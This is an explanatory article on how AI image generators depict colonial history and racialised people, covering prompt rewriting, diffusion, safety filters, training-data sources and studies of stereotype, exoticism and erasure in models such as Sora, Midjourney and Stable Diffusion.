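# How AI image generators misrepresent colonial history, race and the suppression of languages

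## How an image generator answers a request for a picture of the past

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products. People use these models in art, teaching and the media, and some of their requests are for historical scenes, such as a slave market, the signing of a treaty or the pupils of a mission school. The model builds such a scene from patterns it learned by training on a very large collection of pictures and text. The result can look as convincing as a print from an archive and still misrepresent the people, the place or the meaning of the event.

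Colonial history is hard for image generators to depict because colonisers made a large share of the surviving pictures of it, and historians, communities and states still dispute much of what happened and why. A prompt such as "children punished for speaking their own language in a colonial school" doesn't specify a place, date or people, but schools in many parts of the world did this, and their methods differed from place to place.

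### From the prompt to the picture

When someone types a request for a picture of the past into a chat window, several programs process it before the picture appears. Each program can add to the request or remove part of it.

In many commercial systems, a language model first rewrites the prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, call this step prompt revision. The model expands, translates or otherwise changes the user's words, and people who use the web versions usually never see the new text. OpenAI's guide for developers gives a harmless example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the request had left slightly unclear, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is "heartwarming",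 although the user had not asked for a mood.

Google's rewriter for its Imagen models worked in the same way. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* includes rewrites of a request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh. One specified a tuxedo and a dramatic shadow, while another added a "proud posture" and a "slightly chaotic atmosphere". Developers could switch this rewriter off, though Google warned that the pictures might then be worse and match the prompt less well. They could not switch off rewriting for DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft offered through its cloud service.

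Suppose a rewriter turns the school prompt into "a stern teacher stands over a row of children in a dusty classroom, golden light through wooden shutters, old photograph". The rewriter has added the teacher, the dust, the light and the photographic style, and has removed any mention of the language, and with it the reason for the punishment. The image generator then works from this text instead of the user's. Urman and colleagues built a large test to measure how much the rewriting alone changes the finished picture.

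A text encoder then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the neighbouring tokens. Words that appeared in similar contexts during training end up with similar vectors, so the vectors reflect associations as well as meanings. In English captions, "colonial" refers to a style of house about as readily as to an empire. The encoder in the early Stable Diffusion models took in at most 77 tokens and dropped the rest, so details past that limit could not affect the picture. Older encoders also tended to preserve nouns better than the relations between them. This matters for a phrase like "punished for speaking" because it states a cause, which, unlike "school" or "children", has no obvious visual counterpart.

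The picture itself often starts from noise, a grid of random values much like the static on an untuned television. This is how a diffusion model works. In training, developers add noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the spoiled picture and the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the system begins with nothing but noise, estimates it, removes a little, and repeats the operation until an image remains. Many diffusion models also strengthen the pull of the text. At each step the network makes one estimate without the prompt, e₀, and another with it, e₁, and the system then uses

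e = e₀ + w(e₁ − e₀)

where w is a number that the developer or the user sets. At w = 1 the system takes the prompted estimate as it stands. Above 1 it goes further in whatever direction separates pictures with such a caption from pictures in general. The output then matches the words more plainly, and different pictures from the same prompt grow more alike. For the school prompt this would mean more of whatever the model associates with colonial schools.

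Some systems do not use noise. OpenAI (2025) contrasted its DALL·E models, which use diffusion, with GPT-4o's image generation, which is autoregressive. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces already made, much as a language model produces a sentence. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes an image model of the same name, built on a general Gemini model that takes in text, images, audio and video. Google has moved developers towards such models. Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel*, a page for app developers, carries a notice that the whole Imagen line would shut down as early as June 2026, with Gemini image models as the replacement.

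Rewriting the prompt, encoding it and making the picture are harder to separate in these systems. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) makes them harder still to separate, because the system can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched one before it makes an image. Given the school prompt, it might find a real school and get the uniforms right, or it might just as easily find the most famous photograph of such a school and imitate its look.

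OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety filters that apply before and after a picture is generated. Language models check the request before it goes to the image generator. A monitoring model then checks all the text and images that go in, and the finished picture before the user sees it. If the request fails any of these checks, no picture appears.

The school prompt is difficult for such filters because it combines children and punishment in one scene. Google Cloud screens both prompts and images for violence, and for photorealistic pictures of children that violate the company's safety policies. Developers who build on Google's models can use the setting in Google Cloud's *Class PersonGeneration (1.144.0)* to apply stricter limits, either allowing adults but not children or excluding people altogether. An app that uses either option cannot show the children this prompt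 asks for.

Safety training can also change a picture instead of blocking it. OpenAI trained its thinking mode to turn requests that break the rules into safe ones, so a request for a picture of a beating might produce one of a scolding. There are good reasons to block realistic pictures of adults hitting children, but a filter that makes no allowance for history will remove the violence from pictures of colonial classrooms. What counts as harmful also depends on who wrote the rules, and Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Going PLACES* that developers have based these safeguards largely on Western norms.

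### What the prompt leaves open

Before drawing this scene, an illustrator would ask which colony and decade it showed, whose language was involved, who did the punishing, and how. A sentence can leave all of this open and still make sense, but in a picture every visible child needs skin, hair, clothes and an expression. The walls and the light suggest a climate and a date, and the whole image has to look like a photograph, a painting or an engraving.

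An image generator can add details to a request before it makes any image. When Urman and colleagues gave Imagen the prompt "a couple", its prompt rewriter returned a description of a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, he in a light blue linen shirt and she in a white sundress.

The model fills in the remaining details roughly according to how often they appear in its training pictures. A text-to-image model approximates a probability distribution over pictures given a prompt, p(picture | prompt), and each request draws a sample from it. If most training pictures with captions about colonial schools show a white teacher in front of rows of dark-skinned pupils, most samples will too, even when the prompt doesn't mention race. Visual details also tend to appear together. A sepia picture is more likely to include a sun helmet, and a picture with a sun helmet is more likely to include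 palm trees. A colonial school could also have had an African teacher who beat pupils on the orders of an inspector who never visited, but the model is unlikely to show this unless the user describes it.

Which combinations are common in the training data depends on who took the pictures and who put them online. Urman and colleagues point out that the training sets come disproportionately from Western sources, especially the United States. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) use a phrase from Cetinić's earlier work, "cultural snapshots", to describe models that carry the associations in their training data and the choices their developers made. Those choices include rewriting, filtering and later rounds of training, which can move a system's output away from the frequencies in the training data, sometimes a long way.

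The picture also depends partly on chance. The starting noise differs from one request to the next, and the revised prompt may differ too, as with Google's two raccoons. A single strange picture of a colonial school is therefore weak evidence about the model that made it. To find a tendency, a researcher has to generate many pictures from the same request and count how often a feature appears.

### Stereotype, caricature, flattening and erasure

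Critics use several words for what goes wrong in these pictures. The words describe different faults, which need different evidence, but critics often use them interchangeably.

A stereotype is a fixed set of traits that the model applies to a group regardless of the request or the individual. For example, it is a stereotype if the model shows African pupils barefoot and in torn clothes both when the prompt is about punishment and when it is about a prize-giving at a school for chiefs' sons. A single picture of one barefoot pupil is not a stereotype, since many pupils did go barefoot.

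Caricature exaggerates the traits thought to mark a group until they dominate. A child at a desk, for example, may have lips and eyes so swollen that they take over the face. A viewer can recognise this without comparing the image with others.

Flattening reduces a varied people or a disputed past to a narrow set of visual signs. For example, an image generator flattens when it answers requests for a colonial school in Senegal, in Java and in Manitoba with the same whitewashed room, blackboard and map of the empire. Nothing in the room is insulting, but three very different places look the same. Urman and colleagues treat stereotyping as a special case of flattening, in which the narrow set of signs is also stereotypical, so a model can flatten a culture without stereotyping it.

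Erasure means leaving out people, events or distinctions that belong in the picture. The clearest example is a tidy classroom of pupils bent over their slates, with nobody being punished, when the user asked for a scene of punishment. Other erasures are harder to notice because the user didn't know to ask for what was left out. Few people would notice the absence of an older pupil whom the teacher has told to inform on the others.

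These faults overlap in practice. A model that always draws the same kind of colonial school flattens the subject and erases every school that looked different.

### Three standards for judging a historical picture

How good a picture of the past is depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparison is with documented facts. If the prompt names a school and a year, someone can check each detail of the picture against records of the building, uniforms, staff and punishments. The school prompt is hard to check this way because it refers to thousands of schools over several centuries, and almost any classroom will resemble one of them.

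A looser standard is whether the mix of people and objects is plausible for the time and place. A plastic chair in an 1890 classroom fails because it is an anachronism, an object that does not belong to the period, and this is clear without the records of a particular school. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić apply the same idea to people by comparing the races and genders in generated pictures with an estimate of who would plausibly have been there. This works best on large sets of pictures, where proportions are meaningful. It also requires a trustworthy estimate, which is hard to get for many colonial settings.

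The remaining standard is whose viewpoint the picture takes. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić write that historical representation involves cultural memory and collective identity as well as factual accuracy. A picture takes a colonial viewpoint when it shows colonised people and their land as the colonisers saw them, or wished to present them. For the school prompt, the generator might compose the scene like a mission's fundraising photograph, with the teacher upright in the centre and the children looking grateful and clean.

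Such a picture could pass both of the other tests. The uniforms might match the records in every detail, and every person and object in it might be plausible, because missions did take photographs like that. It would still show the school as the mission wanted donors to see it and leave out the punishment.

An image can convey the effect of a colonial school's language rule and still get the facts wrong. A classroom shown from a child's height, with the teacher's hand large in the foreground and a pupil who has stopped speaking in the middle of a word, may better show what the rule did to children, but a ballpoint pen on an 1890s desk would still be an error. An image can also be plausible for the period but wrong for the school named in the prompt, such as a mixed class at a school that took only boys. And a scene that took place once, at one unusual school, becomes misleading when a model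 returns it for every colonial school in the world.

Checking an image against historical records cannot show whether its style is appropriate. A sepia tint that the user did not request contradicts no record, but it makes the events look old and finished, which living people who went to such schools may not accept. Records also cannot establish the correct viewpoint. Former pupils, their grandchildren, the church that ran the school and the state that paid for it may each want a different picture, so a researcher's judgment of the viewpoint depends on which of them the researcher asks.

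## What models take from colonial-era pictures

Colonial governments, missions, settlement companies and photographic studios made pictures for people at home. Charles Heaphy pictured Thorndon Flat in Wellington in the early 1840s for Britons who might buy land there or emigrate as labourers, and he misrepresented the number of immigrant ships in a way that would have reassured them. Libraries and museums later collected such pictures and put many of them online, where anyone building a training set can copy them. Several researchers believe this is why image generators so often show colonised people and their land as the colonisers did.

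### From the archive to the training set

The university library in Frankfurt holds more than 50,000 photographs that the German Colonial Society, which campaigned for overseas colonies, and its successors collected between 1887 and 1943. Many are lecture slides, and some show violence. The collection has been open to the public since 1999. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) examines 62,519 records from the collection's catalogue.

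Most of these records contain little history. Only 23% have a date and 34% a photographer, and the title is often just a shelfmark. The librarians who wrote them had no resources to research who or what the pictures showed, so they described what they could see. One photograph is tagged "man, spear, weapons, population". Most of the people named in the catalogue are colonial officials and politicians. A name appears in 22.0% of the records classed as European but in only 3.5% of those classed as African. Most of the names in the African records belong to titled rulers, such as Samuel Maharero, or are descriptions, such as "2 plantation workers".

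Captions can lose more detail when photographs are copied. The archive holds one photograph as a print and two lantern slides. The print's caption gives the village and the activity, but the slides have only the label of a lecture series. A model trained on one of the slides would have no way to connect the scene with that village.

Large training sets have often taken their captions from web pages. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, describe how the non-profit LAION built LAION-5B, a set of 5.86 billion pictures with text, from image links and their alternative text. Alternative text is a short description in a page's code for people who cannot see the picture. A museum's page might also have an essay explaining that the photographer staged the scene or that the sitter was a prisoner, but the data set leaves the essay out. The model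 trains on the picture and its short label, which the picture's colonial owner may have written.

Heritage collections attract a lot of this copying. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 institutions with online collections. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 blamed programs that gather data to train AI. Institutions with this problem were probably more likely to answer the survey. Some operators of these programs hide their identity, so the survey cannot link particular collections to particular models.

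Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) document in *Public Domain 12M* how they built an open training set. They gathered 23.1 million pictures from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons (the media library behind Wikipedia), and a smaller batch of nature photographs, then cut the total from about 38 million to 12.4 million. They took only pictures free of copyright, and they acknowledge that digitised material of this kind over-represents older content and the West. *Understanding Museum Exhibits using Vision-Language Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar tilt towards European and American objects in another large museum dataset, and attributes it partly to small museums that have not digitised their holdings.

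Meyer and colleagues searched their pictures and records for known ethnic slurs and checked the pictures for nudity, which together flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images. A staged portrait of a "native" would normally pass, since it need not contain either. The researchers also replaced the original descriptions with machine-generated captions, partly to protect privacy, and left the collections' own records out of the first release. New captions can remove an insulting period label, but they can also lose the date, the place and the photographer's name, and they don't change the composition that the photographer chose for a colonial audience.

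Developers also filter pictures using a program that predicts how attractive each one is. LAION's program scores pictures from 1 to 10, and LAION used it to select the pictures on which Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. About 21% of the European paintings and 8% of the photographs scored 6 or more, but none of the 6,191 pictures from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. In a separate collection of mostly Western art, realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits scored highest.

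A strict filter of this kind would tend to keep a settler's painting of an empty valley and discard a photograph of a carving by the people who lived there. A looser filter would discard much less, since more than half of that department's pictures would pass at 4.5, the threshold for LAION's largest filtered set. The department's pictures may score low partly because the program scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects.

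### New Zealand in the 1700s and the 1860s

For *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* (2025), Hellmann, a political scientist at the University of Waikato, asked OpenAI's Sora for scenes from New Zealand's history between the 1700s and the 1860s. Hellmann kept the prompts deliberately vague so that the details would come from the model's defaults. The same prompt repeatedly produced nearly identical pictures.

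The study appeared in *Kōtuitui*, a New Zealand social science journal. According to Scimex's *Colonial bias found in AI-generated images of Aotearoa*, Sora's pictures showed Māori life before colonisation as unchanging, colonisation as peaceful and consensual, and Captain Cook as a calm civiliser.

For "New Zealand in the 1700s", Sora produced a steep forested valley in golden light, with Māori figures as decoration. It showed no gardens and no pā (fortified Māori settlements). Hellmann compares the scene with the work of John Gully, a nineteenth-century landscape painter, and with a wider tradition of colonial painting that helped to justify taking the land by showing it as pristine and unclaimed.

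No photographs of New Zealand exist from the 1700s. If Hellmann is right about the resemblance, the model instead used the style of paintings from the 1800s, when settlers stood to gain from the land seeming empty. New Zealand did have plenty of steep forested valleys, so one picture of such a valley is not an error. But when the model produces much the same valley every time, its pictures of the 1700s leave out the gardens and fortifications.

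Given the prompt "a Māori in the 1860s", Sora produced a sepia studio portrait of a dignified man in a cloak against a plain backdrop. Sepia is a common default for pictures of the period. Hellmann likens the portrait to a carte de visite, a small photograph on card that people bought and collected. European photographers typically staged such portraits of Māori and supplied props to make the sitter look like an "authentic native".

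In that decade, colonial forces were fighting Māori communities and confiscating their land. *Toi Te Mana* (2024), a history of Māori art from Auckland University Press, records that during the New Zealand Wars these forces also seized and destroyed hundreds of waka, the canoes Māori relied on to travel around the country. The portrait shows a man with no sign of these events around him.

The prompt given to Sora asked for a person, and a portrait is a normal way to show one. Māori sitters did pose in studios, so the picture may be a good imitation of a real kind of photograph. A request for a man defending a pā in 1864 might well have produced a battle. Open-ended prompts can't show whether it would, because they test only what a model produces when nobody asks for anything more specific.

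A model's defaults still matter, because a pupil who types "a Māori in the 1860s" may not know there was a war. Hellmann's article for general readers describes the repetition but doesn't count it, and it covers only Sora. It is good evidence of a pattern in that model in 2025, but we can't infer much from it about how common the pattern is in other models.

### Captions for photographs of "human zoos"

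*‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model describes colonial photographs. From the 1870s, organisers in Europe and the United States put colonised people on show in zoos, parks and fairs, often after kidnapping them, and millions of visitors came. Historians call these exhibitions human zoos. In July 2024 the researchers tried to upload 134 photographs of human zoos to version 6 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator that can also describe pictures, but its filters rejected 34. They chose photographs that were already common online because Midjourney was more likely to have trained on them.

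The researchers collected 3,839 captions for the remaining 100 photographs and calculated their percentages from 2,000 of them, 20 for each photograph. The first author coded words and phrases in the captions, drawing on postcolonial theory and on histories of how organisers had presented the exhibitions to the public. The codes fell under five kinds of harm. The team then searched the other captions for further themes and stopped when no new ones appeared.

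| Theme | What counted | Share of 2,000 captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Giving people the wrong origin, or hiding the coercion by describing a wedding, a festival or daily life | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Reducing people to broad labels such as "tribal", or to stock objects such as loincloths | 41.6% |
| Othering | Describing people as exotic, primitive, violent or pitiable | 28.4% |
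| Infantilisation | Describing adults as children, or captives as playful and content | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals, part-animals or objects | 11.1% |

A caption could count under more than one theme, and 202 captions fell under at least three. One photograph, from the Brussels world's fair of 1958, shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl behind a fence. Midjourney captioned it as a scene of inclusivity. In 1881, kidnappers took a group of Kawesqar people from what is now Chile to Paris, where organisers advertised them as savages. Midjourney described them as "cavemen" and "barbarians".

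The themes are broad. Essentialism covers "African" and "traditional" as well as "savages", so 41.6% does not mean that two captions in five were abusive. Cultural erasure includes some mistakes a captioner could hardly avoid, since a photograph of people dancing may not show that they were forced to. One person coded the captions, and the researchers acknowledge that sorting them into kinds of harm was partly subjective. They also had no comparison set, such as photographs of white performers at the same fairs, so the study can't show how much worse Midjourney's captions were for colonised people than for others.

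Midjourney's captions included objects that were not in the photographs, which is harder to excuse. The model added boomerangs to a scene of people it had wrongly labelled as Aboriginal Australians, and coconuts and palm trees to a scene of people it had labelled as Hawaiian. These objects must have come from associations it had learned between certain kinds of people and certain props.

A photograph taken in Buffalo in 1901 shows people from Cape Lopez, in what is now Gabon. Alenichev and colleagues found that Midjourney's captions for it were remarkably similar to the historical one, down to words such as "savages". This was one of the closest matches with colonial language, but Midjourney may have read the words off the picture rather than learned to use them from an archive. Of the 100 pictures, 17 had a legible caption on the image itself, and the researchers single out this one as a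 case where the model seemed to respond to the caption.

These results are only indirect evidence about image generation, because captioning turns pictures into words and a company may use a separate model for each task. If Midjourney links a photograph of Kawesqar captives with "cavemen", its training material probably linked such pictures with such words, and a generator trained on similar material may have learned the same link. But the captions don't show whether the generator would draw the Kawesqar as cavemen when a prompt asks for them by name.

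Captioners can also affect image generators directly, because developers use them to label training pictures. Meyer and colleagues did this with a different program. Suppose a captioner describes a photograph of captives as "happy people at an African festival". An image generator trained on this pair will learn to use the captives' clothes, poses and surroundings when someone asks for an African festival. Even if the original caption was racist, replacing it with this one would hide that the photograph shows captives.

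### Where the resemblance comes from

In *AI's Colonial Archives*, a joint talk in April 2023, Qadri and Gupta argued that visual archives shape how models depict the global south. They and their colleagues compared generated images with historical ones and found the same ideas about race, class and gender in both. They noted that archives made within the global south often reflect the same outlook, so replacing a European collection with a local one would not necessarily remove it.

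Hellmann's comparison with Gully and cartes de visite also depends on a trained viewer recognising a style, and it cannot show how that style reached the model. Hellmann considers it "highly likely" that Sora learned partly from online archives and museum collections, but says the precise sources are unknown. Alenichev and colleagues write that they "can only speculate" about how colonial descriptions entered Midjourney's captions.

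Developers could answer the question, but they have become more secretive about their training data. Stability AI disclosed that it trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION's datasets. Taylor and colleagues point out that, for a 2024 version, the company gave only a vague description that mentioned synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

The colonial look could also have come from other sources. Golden light on an empty valley, for example, is common in travel photography. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants who assessed pictures of their own cultures traced colonial or outsider views to tourist photographs and to humanitarian images that emphasise victimhood. They too were inferring the source from how the pictures looked, but their answers show that people who know a culture well don't always think of an archive first.

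The pictures rated most attractive in LAION's data also complicate the archive explanation. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the pictures scoring 6.5 or more came from sites such as DeviantArt and 500px, where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. A photographer working today may have picked up the image of the empty valley from earlier paintings, calendars and films. A model trained on that photographer's work could then reproduce a colonial way of seeing without training on any colonial-era pictures.

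Recent users may have contributed too. Some of Midjourney's captions contained the phrase "in the style of" or the code that Midjourney users type to set a picture's proportions. This suggests that the captioner was trained partly on users' prompts, so a phrase like "exotic tribe" could have come from someone making fantasy art in 2023. Prompt revision, which Urman and colleagues studied, could also have added the golden light. Some AI-generated pictures contradict the archive altogether, such as those of Black slave owners and colonisers in Africa Is Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024).

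The cause matters because better labels on museum websites would do little about an empty valley that came from travel photographs. On present evidence, colonial archives are a likely source of what Hellmann saw, but there is no good estimate of how much they contributed compared with other sources.

A first step in tracing the influence of colonial-era pictures on a model would be to find them in its training data. Anyone can search Public Domain 12M for Gully's landscapes or studio portraits of Māori, and OpenAI could search Sora's training data for the same pictures. Finding them would show that the model could have learned from them, but not that they shaped the result, since a set of billions of pictures will contain some of almost everything.

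If a generated portrait reproduced the painted backdrop or carved chair of one particular studio, that would be stronger evidence that the model had drawn on that studio's photographs. A plain backdrop and a cloak are too common to identify a source.

The best test would be to train one model on a full set of pictures and another on the same set without its colonial-era pictures, then give Hellmann's prompts to both. Researchers would also need a third model trained without the same number of modern landscapes and portraits, since removing any large group of pictures might alter the results. If the empty valley became rarer only in the model trained without colonial-era pictures, this would be good evidence that those pictures had caused it. Researchers could also keep the pictures and replace only their period captions, to separate the effect of the captions from that of the compositions.

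Meyer and colleagues built Public Domain 12M to be large enough to train a text-to-image model from scratch, so this kind of experiment is feasible outside the big companies. The result would apply to Sora only if Sora's training data had a similar mix of pictures, and OpenAI would have to disclose that mix for anyone outside the company to check.

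## Stereotype, caricature and exoticism in pictures of racialised people

Image generators can reproduce the look of a colonial photograph even when the prompt doesn't mention the past. In 2025, Stable Diffusion produced shirtless people in face paint and ornaments for prompts like "A person from Papua New Guinea cooking". Researchers have tested such present-day prompts more often than historical ones. Their results matter for pictures of the past because a model probably uses the same associations when a user adds a date.

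### Who appears for "a person"

The early evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) gave version 2.1 of the model 136 prompts based on "a front-facing photo of a person", varying the gender, continent and country. They generated 50 pictures for each prompt and compared the sets using CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into vectors. The cosine of the angle between two pictures' vectors measures how similar the pictures are, with a score near 1 meaning very similar.

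By CLIP similarity score, the pictures of "a person" were slightly closer to those of a man (0.64) than a woman (0.59), and much closer to those of a person from the United States (0.77) than from Ethiopia (0.34) or Papua New Guinea (0.31). Pictures of a "person from Oceania" were also much closer to those of an Australian (0.77) than a Papua New Guinean (0.31). CLIP has biases of its own, so the researchers checked the scores by eye. They also saw no Indigenous people in the pictures of Americans. Australia has more people than Papua New Guinea, so an Australian is a reasonable answer for any single picture of someone from Oceania, but population size doesn't justify leaving Indigenous people out of a whole set.

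Ghosh and Caliskan also found incidentally that Stable Diffusion kept returning black squares for women from some countries, because its filter had flagged the pictures as unsafe. A detector for sexual content gave the pictures of Venezuelan women an average "sexy" score of 0.77, compared with 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. Ethiopian (0.14) and Japanese (0.13) women scored about as low as British women, so the scores did not simply divide white women from everyone else.

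Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, examined whole scenes as well as faces. For "an Ethiopian man", Stable Diffusion often drew someone who looked malnourished, and for "an Iraqi man" it could draw soldiers and war. It drew an American man's car as shiny and new, but Ethiopian and Iraqi men's cars as broken. The prompt "an African man and his mansion" still produced a simple hut, although a Google image search for the same words found a man in front of an ornate house. The researchers deliberately chose striking examples, which show what the model could produce but not how often it did so.

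Newer models still default to white people, but no longer always to men. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, made 3,200 pictures with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, using four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". More than 96% of the people looked white in both models' pictures. OpenAI's model produced more men than women, while Google's produced more women. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, had also found a white default in Stable Diffusion XL, by closely reading 180 pictures instead of scoring them.

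### The same costume for every activity

When a prompt names a people, image generators often show the person in clothes associated with that people. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) call this exoticism in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They mean that a model overuses particular features of a culture, often at the expense of accurate detail, and keeps using them when the prompt changes.

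To test for it, they asked Stable Diffusion XL for people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, shopping or playing football. Thirteen of the countries were in the global south, and the others were the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They then used CLIP to score how similar each set was to plain pictures of a person from the same country. The score should be high if the model draws much the same person each time, and low if the clothes and surroundings change to suit the activity.

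| Country | At home | Cooking | On a flight | Playing sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Colombia | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Egypt | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The average across all activities was 0.40 for the three northern countries and 0.74 for the other thirteen, with Papua New Guinea highest at 0.88. In the pictures, Mexicans wore sombreros at work and at home. Sudanese people wore white robes and turbans on a plane and in the kitchen, while British and American cooks wore aprons.

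The gap is large, but the choice of countries probably widened it. The researchers picked southern countries partly because earlier work had found bias there, and northern ones because models were known to handle them well, so 0.74 is not an estimate for the global south as a whole. The score also covers the entire picture, including faces and backgrounds. A model that draws every Papua New Guinean with the same face would score high even if it drew their clothes accurately. The number of pictures used for each score is also unclear, because the main text gives 25 per prompt and the appendix gives two. The researchers made only a few pictures with DALL-E 3 for comparison, so the scores apply to Stable Diffusion XL alone.

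*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) avoids several of these problems by covering 206 nationalities and labelling the clothes directly. The study tested DALL-E 3, and a later version added Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Nano Banana Pro). Each model made one picture per nationality for each of five activities: cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop.

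Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Of Gemini's 21 pictures of couples from the Middle East and North Africa cooking at home, 19 included traditional dress. Gemini, the newer model, used such dress somewhat less than DALL-E 3 overall (25.7% against 31.1%), but it more often put joggers and footballers in clothes impractical for sport (18.2% against 13.6%). These clothes included business suits, so not all were ethnic costume.

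One picture per case is weak evidence about any single country. Alsudais reran one country's football prompt ten times, and nine of the pictures again showed clothing that was both traditional and impractical. The regional pattern is based on many more pictures and is strong evidence that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2022 and 2023.

### How a label becomes a costume

The most likely explanation is that photographers name a nationality or people in a caption mainly when it is the point of the picture. Suppose an agency has 1,000 photographs of people in Papua New Guinea, 950 of them in everyday clothes and 50 in ceremonial dress. Photographers named the country in the captions of 80% of the ceremonial pictures but only 4% of the everyday ones, which usually have captions like "woman buying vegetables". The country's name therefore appears in the captions of 40 ceremonial pictures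 and 38 everyday ones. Ceremonial dress appears in 5% of all the photographs, but in 51% of those from which a model can learn what "Papua New Guinea" looks like.

Poverty can become associated with a label in the same way. Captions on news and aid photographs mention Ethiopia when there is a famine, but few people caption a picture of an office in Addis Ababa with the worker's nationality. This would explain the malnourished men that Bianchi and colleagues saw, even if no one had described Ethiopians in general as starving.

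Naming an activity in the prompt does not necessarily remove the costume, because both can fit in the same picture. The model associates "playing football" with a ball and a field, and "from Yemen" with a robe, so it can draw a man in a robe kicking a ball. "American" appears with so many kinds of clothing that it has little effect on what people wear, so their clothes depend on the activity.

Later steps can strengthen the association. When a diffusion model gives the prompt more weight, it favours a headdress over a T-shirt because the headdress is more distinctive. Prompt revision can also add the word "traditional" before the generator starts.

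The programs used to score pictures may also contribute. Alsudais used CLIP and two other models to score how well each picture matched its prompt. On average, all three scored traditional dress higher when the prompt named a country. When the country was removed, the other two models scored ordinary clothes higher, while CLIP's results were mixed. LAION used CLIP to filter out mismatched pictures and captions when it built LAION-5B, so the filter may have favoured pictures of people in traditional dress when the caption named a country. However, the differences in CLIP's scores were small, and Alsudais tested generated pictures, not photographs from the web.

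Some labels have no visible form, so a picture has to supply one. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), models gave a Christian character a cross and a Jewish character a kippah, and repeatedly drew a North Korean defector in worn-out or military-looking clothes. A human illustrator might well do the same, since viewers couldn't otherwise tell that the person was a defector, but the sign then defines the person.

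### When the costume becomes a caricature

White robes are ordinary clothing for men in Sudan. If they appear in every picture of a Sudanese man, the model is hiding the variety of Sudanese dress, but no single picture is absurd. Ghosh and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion pictures of Egyptians cooking dinner or sitting on a plane while wearing the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs. Each of these pictures is a caricature, because it reduces a modern person to one ancient royal emblem.

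The same thing happens when a sign of ethnicity or religion replaces something the activity or the prompt requires. Stable Diffusion drew baseball caps when asked for Americans wearing caps, but feathered headgear when asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps. In another pair of pictures, a Hindu surgeon from India wore a surgical cap in the operating theatre, while a Muslim one wore a religious skullcap. The prompts in each pair differ by only one or two words, so the cause is fairly clear, but the researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common such pictures are.

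Caricature can also exaggerate the body. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for a front-facing photo in every prompt. They noticed that the pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated the breasts and hips.

Racist cartoons traditionally made faces ugly, but current image generators seem to make them attractive. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 550 adults in the United States to rate generated faces and photographs of real people. They rated the generated faces as more attractive for all 23 generators with enough pictures to compare, and within each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. A flattering face can still be a caricature with exaggerated features, but these results suggest that generators are unlikely to produce crude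 cartoon faces by default.

### A First Nations man in a Papuan headdress

In their opinion article *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan, academics at Murdoch University in Western Australia, describe a generated picture they saw of an elderly First Nations man wearing a traditional Papuan headdress. In Australia, "First Nations" means Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples, while Papuans come from New Guinea, to the north. This single picture, from an unnamed generator, illustrates a kind of error but does not show how often it happens.

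They suggest that missing labels are part of the cause. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each belonging to a particular people and place, but training pictures of Indigenous clothing or art may not be labelled with the language group.

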